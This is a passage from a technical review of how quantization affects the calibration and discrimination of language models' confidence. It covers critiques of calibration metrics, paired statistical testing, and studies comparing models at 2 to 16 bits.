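| 8-bit (FP8) | 82.0% | 0.2658 | 3.70% | 83.6% | 0.2353 | 2.61% |
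| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 81.9% | 0.2684 | 3.43% | 83.7% | 0.2372 | 2.26% |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 81.3% | 0.2747 | 3.66% | 83.0% | 0.2443 | 2.35% |

Three of the four 4-bit versions have a lower ECE than the original, but all four have a worse Brier score. Blagojevich and Sunderland give no intervals for ECE, so the falls of about 0.2 points may be chance. The larger NVFP4 model also lost 0.65 points of accuracy, well beyond sampling error, yet someone who looked only at ECE would conclude that it was as good as the original or slightly better.

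ECE also ignores every option except the one the model chooses. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. A doctor needs the 10% to be right too, but ECE tests only the 50%. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) shows that most of the common calibration measures can be zero even when a model's full set of probabilities is far from calibrated.

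### The upper bound calibration error

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, proposed a different measure for quantized language models, the upper bound calibration error (UBCE). It is the average confidence on wrong answers and the average shortfall from 100% on right answers, weighted by how common each is. This equals the mean absolute gap between confidence and correctness:

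$$\text{UBCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{c}_i - c_i|$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They prove that UBCE is never lower than the ECE or the Brier score. The proof is correct, but a lower upper bound doesn't imply a lower calibration error.

If every answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model gives a confidence of $q$, the expected UBCE is

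$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

For a model that is right 70% of the time, UBCE falls as its confidence $q$ rises. Lower UBCE is supposed to be better, but the model scores 0.42 with an accurate confidence of 70% and 0.30 with an overconfident 100%. The same change raises ECE from 0 to 0.30 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30, so both correctly get worse. UBCE is lowest when a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and 0% to all others. It therefore mixes up calibration with decisiveness, and a quantized model can have a higher UBCE simply because it has become less overconfident.

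When Zhong and colleagues applied their repair method to a quantized Qwen model, in one test the Brier score fell by 10% while UBCE rose by 47%. Their Brier scores are the safer evidence, because predicting the true probabilities always gives the best expected Brier score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) calls measures with this property truthful, and notes that grouped ECE with squared gaps is not quite truthful.

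### Comparing a model before and after compression

Both versions should answer the same questions. They mostly get the same ones right, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels in the difference between their scores. To get an interval for that difference, a researcher draws a random sample of the questions with replacement, computes both models' ECE on it, and records the difference. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) used 10,000 repeats to compare two ways of scoring images. One ECE difference of 2.1 points had an interval from 0.1 to 4.2 points, so even a comparison on the same questions may leave the size of a change very uncertain.

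An interval that includes zero doesn't show that compression did no harm, because a small test can miss a large change. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides a statistical toolkit for claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. The researcher first declares a margin $m$, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tests whether the 90% interval for the paired difference lies entirely within $\pm m$. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the test needs about

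$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\,\sigma_d}{m}\right)^2$$

questions, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. For accuracy, $\sigma_d^2$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. That share is typically 14% for compressed models on MMLU, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. Treating the two runs as independent would require 7,727. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many questions as a margin of 2.

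Singh notes that the same test works for any score that has a fixed range and can be computed for each question, though the toolkit has been tried only on accuracy. The Brier score meets both conditions. If the per-question difference in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 620 questions would be enough for a margin of 0.01. ECE is not an average over questions, so it needs the resampling method.

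These measurements require a record of each model's answer and confidence on every question. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), a study of 4-bit benchmarks, could not give paired intervals because such records had not been kept. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None had a margin declared in advance, and none came with the per-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

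Answers can vary between runs of the same model, and comparing models on the same questions doesn't remove this variation. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted identical models and compared 2,400 decisions. In llama.cpp every answer stayed the same, but in vLLM up to 22 changed for the NVFP4 versions. Quantizing to NVFP4 changed 136 to 139. A single restart can understate the noise, since three runs of the larger NVFP4 model differed from one another by 4, 22 and 22 answers. Both the original and the compressed model therefore need repeat runs. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measures the effect of restarting the server separately from the effect of reordering the requests. The two models should also run in the same engine. In the table above, moving the original to another engine changed ECE by up to 0.04 points, at least as much as the change from the original to Q8_0, so those 8-bit results are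 not evidence of a change in calibration.

The tuning sample adds another source of variation. Singh quantized four language models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, giving both methods the same five random tuning samples from one collection of web text. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. On MMLU, accuracy varied between tuning samples 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as expected from the sampling error of the questions. Singh measured accuracy rather than calibration, but both depend on the model's probabilities, which the tuning sample affects. A study of one quantized copy can show how that copy's confidence has changed, but several tuning samples are needed to show what the method usually does.

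## Do quantized language models become overconfident?

Quantization makes a language model more overconfident only if its accuracy drops relative to its confidence. If both fall by three points, the model is no more overconfident than before. Accuracy drops relative to confidence in some quantized models, but in others confidence falls as much as accuracy, or more.

### The first study

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) published the first dedicated study of the question, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* They used GPTQ, tuned on 128 passages of web text, to compress 13 models from 2022 and 2023 to 4 bits: five sizes of BLOOM, six sizes of OPT, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B. They tested the models on six benchmarks of common sense, reading and elementary science, and concluded that quantization tends to increase calibration errors that were already high.

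Their main example is LLaMA on HellaSwag, where calibration error rose 4.1 points from 37.8. The table shows how four models of similar size changed on this benchmark.

| Model | Average confidence | Confidence when wrong | Probability given to the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 96.26% → 96.30% | 95.64% → 95.62% | 46.24% → 45.23% |
| OPT-6.7B | 96.51% → 96.50% | 95.57% → 95.55% | 50.37% → 49.78% |
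| Mistral-7B | 96.85% → 96.89% | 95.02% → 95.13% | 61.14% → 59.73% |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.80% → 96.48% | 95.34% → 95.13% | 56.83% → 53.69% |

These figures only partly support Proskurina and colleagues' summary that quantized models become less confident in both right and wrong answers. Average confidence rose slightly for BLOOM and Mistral, and only LLaMA's fall was statistically significant.

The average probability given to the right option fell for all four models. This differs from confidence, which is the probability a model gives to the option it chooses. On HellaSwag, the average probability of the right option is almost the same as accuracy, because a model that puts about 97% on its chosen option gives the right option nearly all the probability when it chooses correctly and almost none when it doesn't. Before quantization, LLaMA gave the right option 56.8% on average and got 56.9% of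 the questions right. The fall to 53.7% therefore mostly reflects lower accuracy, which the other columns imply fell by about 3 points, to roughly 54%. Since LLaMA's average confidence barely moved, its overconfidence grew from about 40 points to 43.

The confidences are so extreme because Proskurina and colleagues scored each option by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose each token in one ending is 10% more probable than its counterpart in another. After 30 tokens, the first ending is $1.1^{30} \approx 17$ times as probable, which gives a confidence of 95%. Yang and colleagues average over the tokens instead, which would give only 52% in this example. The confidence levels in the two studies are therefore not comparable, but the changes within each study are still meaningful.

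LLaMA changed in the opposite way on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its average confidence fell from 75.8% to 69.0%. With only two options, the published averages also reveal its accuracy. If $a$ is the accuracy, $\bar{c}$ the average confidence, $\bar{p}$ the average probability of the right option and $c_w$ the average confidence in wrong answers, then

$$\bar{c} - \bar{p} = (1-a)(2c_w - 1)$$

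because $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{p}$ differ only on wrong answers, where the right option gets whatever the chosen one leaves. The formula gives an accuracy of 74.9% before quantization, close to the reported 75.1%, and 72.4% afterwards. LLaMA's average confidence was thus within a point of its accuracy before quantization and about 3.5 points too low afterwards. The same 4-bit model was more overconfident than the original on one benchmark and underconfident on another.

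This change doesn't show up in the study's calibration errors, because the errors for the two-option benchmarks can't be ordinary ECE. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On XStory, where the model picks the ending of a short story, LLaMA had an average confidence of 95.0% and an accuracy of 76.8%, so its ECE must be at least 18 points, but the reported error is 5.0. On BoolQ, the reported error is 37.8 points below average confidence for 10 of the 13 models, and 37.8% is the share of BoolQ questions whose answer is "no". The calculation seems to have compared confidence with how often one answer occurs instead of how often the model was right. On the benchmarks with more options, including HellaSwag, the errors are close to confidence minus accuracy, as expected for such overconfident models. The conclusion that quantization worsens calibration is based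 on those benchmarks.

### Less confident when right, more confident when wrong

Zhong and colleagues tested three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared each with two 4-bit versions, one made with GPTQ and one with the bitsandbytes library (BNB). The questions came from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The prompts listed the answer options, but the models wrote out their answers. Each model answered every question seven times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Every model then judged the pooled answers of all the models.

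They measured two kinds of confidence, both different from the probability of a chosen option. For the first, they asked the model whether an answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

For the second, they showed the model the answer along with some alternatives and asked it to state its confidence as a number.

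Error rose in 41 of 48 comparisons. Half of the 48 use the upper bound calibration error, which rewards overconfidence in answers that are probably right. The other half use the Brier score, which rose in 21 of 24. Llama's Brier score rose in all eight cases, by 2% to 48% of its original value. Qwen's also rose in every case, by up to 36%. Mistral's stayed within 3% of the original and fell in three cases.

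Pooling the answers makes these Brier scores easier to interpret. Every version of a model judged the same answers, so the share of correct answers was the same for all of them. A higher Brier score must come from worse calibration or discrimination, not from lower accuracy at answering questions. However, the results describe how well a model judges a mixture of its own and other models' answers, and it may be better or worse at judging only its own.

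Zhong and colleagues list the instruction-tuned Qwen model as the original, but the BNB version they list derives from the base model. Instruction tuning can change calibration a great deal, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of quantization. Without those results, the Brier score rose in 17 of 20 cases.

Zhong and colleagues describe the quantized models as underconfident in correct answers and overconfident in incorrect ones. Suppose, for example, that a model gets half its answers right before and after quantization, but its confidence falls from 85% to 80% on right answers and rises from 65% to 70% on wrong ones. Its average confidence stays at 75%, so it is no more overconfident overall. But the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 20 points to 10, which makes confidence less useful for deciding which answers to check. Raising all the confidences would improve them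 for right answers but worsen them for wrong ones, and lowering them would do the reverse.

Their evidence for this pattern comes from two plots. In one, quantized versions of Llama gave lower yes-or-no confidence to correct answers, and in the other, quantized versions of Qwen stated higher confidence in incorrect answers. The plots therefore don't establish that the same model had both problems. Two individual cases from Llama fit only half of the pattern. The original stated 75% confidence in a correct answer about beavers, and the GPTQ version stated 25%. The original also stated 75% confidence in a wrong answer about chemical elements, but both quantized versions improved on this by stating 50%.

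They also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Error rose in 8 of 12 comparisons, fell for both versions of the smallest model and barely changed for the largest, so the results are more mixed than their claim that the problem exists at every size. These tests used only the upper bound measure, so even the clear changes may reflect how decisive the models were.

### Eight models on nine benchmarks

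Yang and colleagues ran a broader test with option probabilities. They tested eight 4-bit instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks, giving 72 model-benchmark pairs. The table shows how often the quantized model did worse than the original. NF4 is a 4-bit format in the BNB library that needs no tuning sample, and the three GPTQ versions differ only in their tuning samples.

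| Quantizer | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 85% | 67% | 85% | 82% |
| GPTQ, random questions and answers | 83% | 61% | 76% | 86% |
| GPTQ, WikiText | 76% | 58% | 64% | 83% |
| GPTQ, C4 web text | 83% | 65% | 68% | 78% |

Quantization worsened ECE less consistently than it worsened accuracy. If it had no effect on ECE and the 72 pairs were independent, about half would get worse by chance, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The lowest figure, 58%, is within the range that chance could produce, but 67% is nearly three standard deviations above half. The pairs are not independent, because the same eight models appear on every benchmark, so even 67% is weaker evidence than a gap of that size would normally be.

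The average change in ECE was also small. On six benchmarks of ordinary multiple-choice questions, NF4 and GPTQ with WikiText each raised ECE by 1.5 points on average. On the other three, NF4 raised it by 1.2 points and GPTQ with WikiText lowered it by 0.9. The Brier score worsened more often than ECE in every row of the table, probably because it also reflects lost accuracy and discrimination.

Yang and colleagues then looked at confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages. Overconfidence here is average confidence minus accuracy. The second group of benchmarks consists of ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a test of whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

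| Benchmarks | Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary | Original | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Six ordinary | GPTQ | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Six ordinary | NF4 | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Three others | Original | 64.8% | 83.6% | 72.3% | 11.3 | 14.8 |
| Three others | GPTQ | 63.2% | 80.9% | 70.4% | 10.5 | 13.9 |
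| Three others | NF4 | 62.4% | 83.5% | 72.3% | 11.2 | 16.9 |

The GPTQ version in this table used random questions and answers as its tuning sample. It lost confidence about as fast as accuracy, and was slightly less overconfident than the original on both groups. The NF4 version kept most of the original's confidence but lost accuracy, so its overconfidence rose by about 2 points. On the ordinary benchmarks, both versions had a narrower gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The GPTQ version's gap narrowed because its confidence fell more on right answers than on wrong ones. Its confidence in wrong answers did not rise, so it showed only half of the pattern that Zhong and colleagues described.

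Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, also found that confidence often falls. They tested 4-bit and 8-bit BNB versions of Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five benchmarks. The 4-bit models were slightly less confident than the originals in most cases. In one of the largest changes, Llama-2's confidence when classifying toxic comments fell by 13%, which roughly matched the 14% fall in its accuracy.

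Calibration depended on the model as well as on the number of bits. The Qwen models had equal or higher calibration error after quantization, while Mistral's calibration tended to improve. Llama-2's results were mixed at 4 bits but consistently better at 8. Singh and Sajjad considered the overall effect on calibration minor. Their results mainly show how strongly the outcome depends on the choice of models, rather than contradicting the more pessimistic studies. Mistral also changed least in the tests by Zhong and colleagues, and testing Mistral alone would have revealed almost no problem.

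### Does a model judge the same subjects well after quantization?

A model's confidence may be more informative in some subjects than in others. A developer who finds it least reliable in science, for example, might send more science answers to a person. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether quantization changes the ranking of subjects by how informative the model's confidence is. The study compared Llama-3-8B at 16 bits and at about 5 bits on 3,000 trivia questions in four subjects, measuring confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

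Cacioli measured the link between confidence and correctness in two ways. One is AUROC. The other is the M-ratio, a measure from the psychology of metacognition, the ability to judge one's own answers:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the model does the task itself. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ at which an ideal judge would show the observed link between confidence and correctness. An M-ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as you would expect from the model's ability at the task.

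| Subject | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Science | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| History | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.672 | 0.669 |

Arts went from the best subject to the worst by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two versions' M-ratios, although the values in the table give −0.2. The order of the subjects by AUROC did not change. Cacioli concluded that quantization had changed $d'$ by different amounts in different subjects, and that dividing by $d'$ had changed the order of the M-ratios. That explains only part of the change in arts, because meta-$d'$ also fell from 0.86 to 0.54 while $d'$ rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

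The reshuffling may not come from quantization. In Cacioli's earlier study of the same 5-bit model, which used different questions, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects, at 0.79. In the new test it had the highest, at 1.35. The ranking can therefore change a lot without any change in precision. Cacioli also warns that M-ratios become unstable when $d'$ is low, as it was for science in both versions.

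The AUROC result is more reassuring, but it is not strong evidence that the ranking is stable. At 16 bits, arts, history and geography were within 0.012 of one another, and each value has a sampling error of about 0.02. Four subjects would also fall into the same order by chance 1 time in 24. The change in average AUROC is more useful. It fell only from 0.666 to 0.657, so 5-bit quantization did little harm to this model's discrimination.

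### Overconfidence or lost discrimination?

Yang and colleagues found a narrower gap between right and wrong answers after quantization, which suggests but doesn't prove that quantization weakens discrimination. The gap would also narrow if quantization shrank all of a model's margins by the same factor, but with two options this wouldn't change the ranking of answers by confidence. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it can distinguish between the two explanations.

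The random noise that made a model overconfident in the earlier example would also weaken its discrimination. By the same calculation, the noise would lower the AUROC from about 0.74 to 0.70. Temperature scaling would not change the AUROC.

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) found both effects in two small Qwen3 models. They used simple rounding, with one scale for every 64 weights, and tested the models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter among A, B, C and D.

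| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 18.2% | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 33.2% | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 24.0% | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 28.4% | 0.750 |

The smaller model's accuracy fell by 14 points but its confidence did not fall, so its overconfidence nearly doubled. Its AUROC also fell most of the way to the chance level of 0.5. The larger model changed in the same direction, but much less. At 8 and 6 bits, AUROC stayed within 0.005 of the original for both models.

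Part of the smaller model's misplaced confidence came from a bias toward certain letters. Khan and colleagues presented each question with its options in eight orders. At 4 bits, the model often chose the same letter regardless of which option it labelled. On one question about what to use in a power failure, it chose A in four different orders, although only one of them put the torch and batteries at A. Such a model can give a letter high probability for reasons that have little to do with the question.

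Averaging the probabilities over four orders of the options cancels most of this preference, because each option then appears once at each letter. This raised the 4-bit model's accuracy from 35% to 48% and its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66. Its average confidence fell to 39%, so it went from very overconfident to underconfident. Khan and colleagues averaged the original model's answers in the same way, and it also improved, to an accuracy of 55% and an AUROC of 0.72. The preference for letters therefore explains much but not all of the damage. Simple rounding is the crudest form of quantization, and methods such as GPTQ usually do less damage at 4 bits.

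A model can also lose discrimination with little loss of accuracy. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model, on identifying food in photographs, some clean and others with defects such as blur or glare. Quantization to 4 bits lowered accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but it lowered the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. Confidence was measured as the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer.

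ECE would not have revealed this loss, since it was between 1% and 7% for every version and kind of confidence in the study. A low ECE can be misleading. When the uncompressed model stated its confidence as a number, its ECE was only 1.1% but its AUROC was 0.56, because it stated roughly 90% confidence almost every time and was right about 90% of the time. The average probability of its tokens had a higher ECE of 5.3% but separated right answers from wrong ones far better.

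The size of the fall in AUROC is uncertain because Ferdous averaged the AUROC over 19 conditions that used the same 100 photographs and had only about ten wrong answers each on average. A change in how the quantized model replied may also have contributed to the fall. The model was supposed to write its answer and a confidence on two lines, but in about a third of cases it gave no readable confidence, often because it wrote only the name of the dish. The first token's probability is split between starting with the name and starting in the requested format, so a reply that starts with the name may have a low first-token probability even when the model has identified the dish correctly.

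However, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* that discrimination, measured with the entropy of the token probabilities, peaked in 4-bit models instead of falling. Given this result and the small change Cacioli found at 5 bits, quantization probably does not always reduce discrimination.

Some quantized models are overconfident, such as Qwen3-0.6B after simple rounding to 4 bits, but this is not a general rule. With careful 4-bit quantization of models with several billion parameters, average confidence often falls along with accuracy, and overconfidence changes by only a few points in either direction. Lost discrimination, meaning that confidence separates correct from incorrect answers less well, explains more of the evidence, including the higher Brier scores in cases where ECE hardly changes. For the larger models,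 this explanation is likely but not established, because the clearest falls in AUROC come from models with 2 billion parameters or fewer.

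## How few bits can a model use before its confidence becomes unreliable?

In most tests, a model's confidence changes little at 8 bits and is still useful at 4, but it carries little or no information at 2 bits unless the developer retrains the model. But the number of bits is only a rough guide. One common 8-bit routine does more damage than careful rounding to 4 bits, because it rounds the activations as well as the weights.

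### From 8 bits to 2

Removing one bit from a weight roughly doubles the step between grid points and therefore the rounding error. Khan and colleagues measured this error in their two small Qwen3 models. The second column gives the typical error as a share of the typical weight, calculated from their signal-to-noise ratios.

| Bits | Rounding error | Weights that become zero | ECE, 0.6B model | ECE, 1.7B model |
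|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | 18.2% | 24.0% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 18.3% | 24.0% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 16.7% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 11% | 15.8% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 26% | 35.3% | 51.4% | 35.1% |

Calibration barely changed at 8 and 6 bits but began to worsen at 4. At 3 bits, both models' accuracy was near chance, at 25% and 27% on four-option questions, and their AUROC was 0.50. Yet the smaller model's average confidence was 77%, higher than before quantization.

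The damage depends on more than the size of the error. When Khan and colleagues replaced the 4-bit rounding error in the larger model with random noise of the same size, accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 62% after rounding. They used only simple rounding, so their results show the order in which problems appear rather than a fixed limit on the number of bits.

Models seem to fail differently at 2 bits than at 4. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and asked it to complete simple facts. At 4 bits, the right word was sometimes no longer the model's top prediction, but it usually stayed in the top five. At 2 bits, it fell thousands of places in the ranking, and the model tended to produce common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

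To find out why, they copied activations from the original model into the quantized one at the word naming the subject of the fact. This repaired many of the 4-bit model's answers, so its later layers could still use correct information. It didn't repair the 2-bit model's answers, which suggests that its later layers no longer worked. The errors also differed in direction. At 4 bits they resembled random noise, but at 2 bits they overlapped heavily with the main patterns in the original's activations. The earlier account of compression as noise on the margin is therefore reasonable for 4-bit rounding, but probably not for 2-bit.

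Retraining can prevent some of this collapse. Ayadi and colleagues found that AQLM-PV, a 2-bit method that includes fine-tuning, did relatively well on two of their three question sets. EfficientQAT, which trains the model for low precision, also improved 2-bit models, but they still did worse than higher-precision models.

### Rounding the activations

"4-bit" usually describes a model's weights, but some methods round the activations too. In an early test of how much this matters, Kuang and Wong trained three small image classifiers for mobile devices, ShuffleNetV2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne, on CIFAR-100 and on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images from colorectal cancer slides. They then quantized each network three ways: 8-bit weights and activations, 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and 4 bits for both.

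Calibration and accuracy both worsened as numerical precision fell. With 4-bit weights and activations, all the networks performed terribly on both measures, even on PathMNIST, where the full-precision networks had been accurate and well calibrated.

GhostNet-VGG lost the least. The other two networks use depthwise-separable convolutions, which save computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing them. Yun and Wong (2021) had already found in *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly?* that rounding errors build up faster in such networks. At 8 bits, the accuracy of MobileNet-V1 on ImageNet fell from 71% to 3%, while VGG-19, which uses ordinary convolutions, fell only from 71% to 65%. Yun and Wong also trained small networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the type of convolution. Those with ordinary convolutions lost 4% to 10% of their accuracy, compared with 12% to 42% for the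 depthwise-separable ones.

Yun and Wong attribute much of the problem to channels that share one scale but have very different ranges. If one channel's values cover only a sixteenth of the tensor's range, about 16 of the 256 grid points fall within that channel's range, so it effectively has 4 bits instead of 8.

This explanation only partly accounts for Kuang and Wong's results. They used one scale per tensor only for activations, so the mismatch can explain the damage from 4-bit activations better than the damage from 4-bit weights.

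MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three networks at full precision on CIFAR-100, but its quantized versions were very poorly calibrated. This fits the claim by Xia and colleagues that overconfidence protects a network under quantization. However, the three networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration.

Later work suggests that training data also matter. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested models that match images with text. Quantization often improved calibration in models trained on curated data and worsened it in models trained on noisy web data. The text encoder was much more sensitive to quantization than the image encoder, and quantizing the text encoder raised calibration error by 98%.

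### How many weights share a scale?

Khan and Tiwari tested shared scales on Laya, their model that chooses among named options. They rounded only the weights, using one scale for each tensor, each channel or each group of 32 weights. Before rounding, the model had an accuracy of 87.3% and an ECE of 5.8% on the 1,494 synthetic items.

| Bits | One scale per | Answers changed | Accuracy | Change in ECE (points) |
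|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Channel | 0.5% | 87.5% | +0.1 |
| 8 | Tensor | 3.4% | 86.1% | 0.0 |
| 6 | Group of 32 | 1.5% | 87.6% | +0.1 |
| 6 | Channel | 2.5% | 86.7% | +0.3 |
| 6 | Tensor | 12.8% | 82.0% | +2.3 |
| 5 | Group of 32 | 2.9% | 86.8% | +0.4 |
| 4 | Group of 32 | 5.5% | 85.8% | −0.4 |
| 4 | Channel | 9.6% | 85.2% | +0.5 |
| 4 | Tensor | 75.6% | 25.3% | −2.3 |

With small groups, ECE fell only from 5.8% to 5.4% at 4 bits, well within sampling error. The extra scales need little memory. The 4-bit model takes 333 MiB with groups and 313 MiB with one scale per channel, compared with 804 MiB for the 16-bit original.

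With one scale per tensor, rounding to 6 bits already changed 13% of the answers, and rounding to 4 bits ruined the model, leaving it wrong three times out of four. ECE still fell to 3.5%, which implies that the model's average confidence was close to its accuracy, between about 22% and 29%.

This also happened, to a lesser degree, at 3 bits with small groups. ECE was 4.3%, compared with 5.9% for the original model in the same calculation, even though 15% of the answers changed.

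The worst 8-bit result came from PyTorch's standard "dynamic int8" routine, which stores weights in 8 bits and rounds activations as the model runs. Even with a separate scale for each channel of the weights, it changed 30% of Laya's answers, reduced accuracy to 67.5% and raised ECE by 5 points. Rounding only the weights to 8 bits, again with one scale per channel, changed 0.5% of answers.

Nearly all the damage came from one kind of layer, the output projection of the feed-forward blocks. When Khan and Tiwari left those layers at full precision, only 2.9% of the answers changed. Leaving the attention layers at full precision instead made almost no difference, and 29% of the answers still changed. Rounding only the output projection's weights to 4 bits changed just 3.7% of the answers, so the problem seems to lie in the activations that enter the layer rather than in its weights.

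Each of those activations is the product of two other values, so a few may become very large and make the step coarse for the rest, as the outlying weight did in the earlier example. This is a hypothesis, because Khan and Tiwari did not inspect the activations. They found at least nine 8-bit versions of Laya online, none with a published test of whether its answers had changed.

Rounding activations may also explain an odd result from Singh and Sajjad. Phi-2's calibration stayed similar or improved at 4 bits but changed erratically at 8 bits, where its accuracy on film reviews also fell by 17%. The 8-bit routine they used rounds both activations and weights, while the 4-bit one rounds only weights. They did not test whether this difference was the cause.

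### A larger model with fewer bits

A developer with limited memory can choose between a small model at high precision and a larger one at low precision. Qwen3-8B at 16 bits and Qwen3-32B at 4 bits each take up about 15.3 GB. Ayadi and colleagues asked which kind of model is more reliable for its size. They measured size in total bits, $B$, which is the number of parameters times the bits per weight.

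They started with four Llama 3 models, of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and quantized them to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. The main comparison covers six quantizers: bitsandbytes, AWQ, GPTQ, HQQ, Quanto and AQLM. The models wrote short answers to 1,000 questions from each of several sets, including the trivia questions of TriviaQA. For each bit width, Ayadi and colleagues took the best quantizer at each model size and fitted a curve to its scores:

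$$\text{score}(B) = a(\log B)^2 + b\log B + c$$

If $a$ is negative, the curve rises to a peak at $\log B = -b/(2a)$ and then falls. Each curve has three coefficients and is fitted to at most four model sizes. A curve of this kind can pass exactly through any three points, so it can summarise the results, but a close fit doesn't confirm that reliability follows this shape. Ayadi and colleagues do not present the curve as a law for predicting new models.

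Accuracy rose with total bits. For a given total, 4-bit models were more accurate than 16-bit ones on every question set, but accuracy fell at 3 or 2 bits.

Ayadi and colleagues explain this with the KL divergence between each quantized model's token probabilities and the original's. They measured it for the models with up to 8 billion parameters. The divergence was smallest at 8 bits and still small at 4 bits for every model size. It was clearly larger at 3 bits, though less so in larger models, and very large at 2 bits.

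For the same total number of bits, a 4-bit model can have twice as many parameters as an 8-bit model and four times as many as a 16-bit one. The gain from the added parameters outweighs the small extra divergence caused by the lower precision. Going from 4 bits to 3 allows only a third more parameters, which is usually too few to make up for the greater divergence.

### What peaks at 4 bits?

Reliability followed a different pattern from accuracy. Ayadi and colleagues report that it peaked for moderately sized 4-bit models and was lower for the largest ones. Their main measure is the AUROC of entropy averaged over an answer's tokens. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The AUROC measures how well low entropy picks out the right answers, which is a test of discrimination rather than calibration.

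The results for the uncompressed models on TriviaQA show where the fall comes from.

| Llama model, 16 bits | Accuracy | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 33.8% | 0.683 |
| 3 billion | 54.9% | 0.722 |
| 8 billion | 69.1% | 0.715 |
| 70 billion | 72.8% | 0.503 |

The 70-billion-parameter model was the most accurate, but its entropy was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Among these original models, the drop at the largest size depends on that one model. Ayadi and colleagues report similar trends for OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion, so the drop may not be specific to that model.

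*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports conflicting evidence. Larger models such as Llama-2-13B consistently had a higher AUROC than models with about 1 billion parameters. Token entropy also became less informative under quantization, most clearly on two of the four question sets. Measures that compare the meanings of several sampled answers degraded much less at 4 bits. The apparent peak may therefore depend on the use of token entropy as well as the number of bits.

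Divergence and extra parameters also explain accuracy better than they explain AUROC. Moving from a 1-billion-parameter model at 16 bits to a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits should improve AUROC, as long as quantization does little harm. But beyond about 3 billion parameters, larger original models were more accurate without having a higher AUROC. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one, and the largest did far worse.

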